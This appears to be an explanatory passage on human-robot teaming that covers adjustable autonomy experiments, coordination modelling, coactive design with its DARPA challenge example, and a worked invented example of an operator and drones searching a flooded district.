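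In one experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through a maze. Researchers sometimes hampered the autopilot by adding noise to the robot's sensor, and at other times distracted the operator with puzzles about rotated shapes. People finished in an average of 374 seconds when both they and the software could switch control between operator and autopilot, compared with 419 seconds when only they could. They also rated their workload lower, at 33 points instead of 44. However, the same people had done the slower runs seven months earlier, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

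In the second experiment, 12 people used a real robot to search a university building for toy animals that stood for victims. Operators took 328 seconds when they could switch to automatic control, compared with 366 when they had to steer throughout. When the software could switch as well, they took 350 seconds, which was not reliably different from either. Some operators had left the direct route, for example to read a hazard sign more closely. The software classed this as poor driving, so it and the operator sometimes overrode each other.

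An operator who can choose when to hand over the driving does better than one who has to steer all the time. Whether the software should also be able to make that choice depends on how well it can tell whether an operator is struggling or just curious.

### Counting the work of coordination

A designer can also estimate how much coordination a division of tasks will require before anyone builds the machine. IJtsma and Hargis do this with their graph of functions and the information those functions share. They applied it to a remote operator working with a ground robot that crosses the debris of a damaged nuclear plant.

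Researchers compared ways to divide three tasks between an operator and a robot: finding the robot's position, mapping obstacles and planning the path. They scored each division by how far each party's functions depended on one another rather than on the other party's. They call this score modularity, and a higher score should mean less coordination. The score was highest, at 0.082, when the operator either did all three tasks or left only the path planning to the robot. It was lowest, at −0.163, when the operator planned the path and the robot did the other two tasks. In that case, the operator would constantly need the robot's latest map and position, and the robot would constantly need the operator's latest path.

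IJtsma and Hargis then simulated 135 drives, varying how far ahead the team could see and how old the planned path could be before someone had to update it. The simulation counted every time one party used information that the other had last updated. The robot drove into debris on an outdated plan when there were too few of these exchanges, and the operator did unnecessary work when there were too many. The team needed fewer exchanges when it could see further ahead. A designer might therefore reduce the operator's workload more by improving the robot's sensors than by giving the robot another task.

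The simulated operator and robot acted instantly and never made mistakes, so a real team would need more coordination than the simulation showed. IJtsma and Hargis have also tried the method on only one kind of mission.

Larger teams also have to divide the human share of the work among several people. *Framework for Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Beer, Rieth and colleagues) describes a simulation that counts four kinds of demand on each person: staying aware of the robots and the mission, coordinating with others, handing over work, and having the needed expertise. A designer can use it to compare giving each person a few robots with giving each person one function for all the robots.

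Three people running six drones can divide the work by drone or by task. If each person controls two drones, whoever sees something odd on camera can lower that drone at once. If one person flies all six and another watches all the cameras, they have to talk before lowering a drone, but each can specialise and use a display designed for one job. The simulation counts these demands but does not measure how well people would cope with them.

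### Coactive design

In *Coactive Design* (2014), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argue that designers should start from what people and machines need from each other. Some of the researchers had worked on adjustable autonomy for years and found that the main difficulty was knowing what to adjust and when. The paper also cites the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon, who observed that treating work purely as assigning tasks leaves out the problem of coordination.

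Johnson and colleagues define capacity as everything a party needs to do an activity competently alone, including knowledge, skill, energy and time. A dependency is hard if the work cannot go ahead without help, as when a robot has to move something too heavy for it to lift. It is soft if help is optional but useful, as when someone mentions that it has started to rain. They suspect that handling soft dependencies well often separates great teams from good ones.

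Their method has five steps:

1. Break the job into subtasks, and list the knowledge, sensing and skill each one requires.
2. List the possible arrangements, with each party in turn as the performer and the others as supporters.
3. Rate the performer on each subtask as able to do it alone, able but not fully reliable, able only with help, or unable. Rate each supporter's help as making the work faster, making it more reliable, essential, or impossible.
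4. Choose which arrangements to support, and work out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct.
5. Build the displays, controls and software that this requires, then rate everything again, because each addition can create new needs.

A guide dog illustrates the last step. The dog makes up for its owner's lack of sight, but the owner then needs a way to tell it where to go.

Johnson and colleagues demonstrate the method on a robot built by Terrence Fong, which could avoid obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive through one. To help, an operator had to see the obstacle (observe), count on the robot to ask before going ahead (predict), and give an answer that changed what it did (direct). Fong's solution was a handheld computer that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself.

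Johnson's team also used coactive design in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a simulated contest that DARPA held in 2013 before its contests with real robots. Teams guided a humanoid robot as it crossed rough ground, drove a car and connected a hose. Johnson's team did not write software to recognise the hose, since the operator could do that easily. They tried to automate picking it up by replaying recorded movements, but this often failed. The robot could not detect whether it had a proper grip, and the operator had no chance to check.

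The team then let the operator preview each movement and pause, change, skip or repeat it. In five runs of the hose task, the robot used 50 of these scripts. Half of them ran without intervention, and eight failed, but the team recovered from every failure. The team won the contest with 52 points out of 60 to the runner-up's 39, although both teams' robots fell 12 times.

This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one team using its own method, and the winners may simply have been better engineers. Johnson and colleagues admit that a creative designer could have devised the same features without coactive design. The ratings also depend on the designer's judgment. IJtsma and Hargis add that the method omits the work of coordination and becomes harder to use as teams grow.

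### A constructed example: searching a flooded district

In an invented example, a flood has left 60 households stranded on their roofs. Three drones with heat cameras each search a third of the district, and software flags pictures that may show people. One operator works with the drones and sends out rescue boats.

The designer's ratings are as follows, where "mostly" means able but not fully reliable, and "in part" means able only with help:

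| Subtask | Can the machine do it? | Operator's help | Can the operator do it? | Machine's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose which streets to search first | In part | Essential | Yes | Faster |
| Fly the drones | Yes | None | In part | Essential |
| Find people in the pictures | Mostly | More reliable | In part | Essential |
| Confirm that a household needs a boat | In part | Essential | Mostly | More reliable |
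| Notice a failed camera | No | None | In part | Essential |
| Send the boats | In part | Essential | Yes | Faster |

If the operator and the machine each get the tasks they do better, the machine does the flying and searches the pictures for people, and the operator does everything else. Because the machine does the searching, it sends the operator only the pictures it has flagged.

Suppose three drones each pass a stranded household every 6 minutes for two hours, or 60 households in total. The software correctly flags 48 of them (80%) and also raises 60 false alarms, one for every household passed. The operator spends 20 seconds on each of the 108 flagged pictures, 30 seconds sending each of 48 boats, and 10 minutes choosing streets, for a total of 70 minutes of work.

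The columns on help show a gap in this division of tasks. The operator is supposed to notice when a camera fails but needs the machine's help to do so, and the machine sends nothing that would let the operator tell a failed camera from a street with nobody in it.

Designing for interdependence fills this gap. The operator needs an unflagged picture from each drone every 6 minutes to observe the cameras, a map of upcoming drone movements to predict the search, and a way to reassign streets between drones to direct it. The machine also needs a record of which roofs the boats have cleared, so that it does not flag them again. Checking the 60 extra pictures at 10 seconds each raises the operator's work to 80 minutes, or 67% of the time, just below the 70% at which several studies found that performance suffers.

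Suppose one drone's heat camera fogs over after half an hour, when the drone has passed only 5 of its 20 households. If the operator sees only flagged pictures, the drone finishes its route without a working heat camera, and the team ends the search believing it has covered the whole district. If the operator also gets unflagged pictures, the next one shows the fault within 6 minutes. The operator spends 5 minutes changing the plan, and the other two drones search the missed streets after finishing their own, which takes another 45 minutes.

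| | Divided by who is better | Divided by interdependence |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's work if nothing fails | 70 minutes in 120 | 80 minutes in 120 |
| Households found if nothing fails | 48 | 48 |
| Operator's work if a camera fails | 55 minutes in 120 | 85 minutes in 165 |
| Households found if a camera fails | 36 | 48 |

On an ordinary day, the interdependent division takes 10 extra minutes of work and doesn't help the team find anyone else, but when the camera fails, it helps them find 12 more households. With the other division, the failure reduces the operator's workload because fewer pictures arrive, so a manager who looked only at workload would think the search was going well.

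The extra pictures do not replace the broken camera. The last households wait 45 minutes longer, which may be too long for some. A careful designer using Fitts's list might also have thought of sending unflagged pictures, though nothing in the list suggests it. Software could do this check itself by comparing how many people each drone finds.

### If the machine were better at every subtask

If the designer later rates the machine as better than the operator at all six subtasks, including noticing a failed camera, Fitts's method assigns every subtask to the machine, leaving the operator with no work.

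Coactive design also removes most of the operator's entries. The operator's help is no longer essential, and where it makes the work more reliable, it is worth keeping only if the operator catches mistakes that the machine misses. A second detector of a different type might be a better check than the operator.

Ability is only one reason people and machines depend on each other. Johnson and colleagues also include rules about who may do what. IJtsma and Hargis distinguish whether a party can perform a function, whether it is permitted to, and whether it is accountable for the result. Rating the machine as more capable changes only the first of these.

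| Subtask | People who remain | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which streets to search first | A commander | Someone must answer for who waits longest |
| Fly the drones | None | Helicopter crews nearby need to know the drones' routes, but not to fly them |
| Find people in the pictures | Perhaps a checker | Only if a person catches mistakes that a second detector would miss |
| Confirm that a household needs a boat | The residents | They know who is ill, who is missing and whether they want to leave |
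| Notice a failed camera | None | The software does it better |
| Send the boats | A commander and the boat crews | The commander answers for the crews' safety, and the crews carry out the rescue |

Choosing streets, which takes 10 of the operator's 80 minutes of work, is the only task that clearly remains, and the commander could take it over. The commander could also set a rule for sending boats, such as taking the sick first, instead of approving each trip. One commander might then oversee several districts without operating any drones.

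Some of the remaining human roles could be removed more easily than others. The commander's role depends on the claim that an individual must answer for such choices, so a city willing to hold an agency responsible as a whole could remove it. Robot boats could replace the crews. Even then, the residents would still have a role, because the rescue is for them and the software has to ask them to find out whether they want to leave home.
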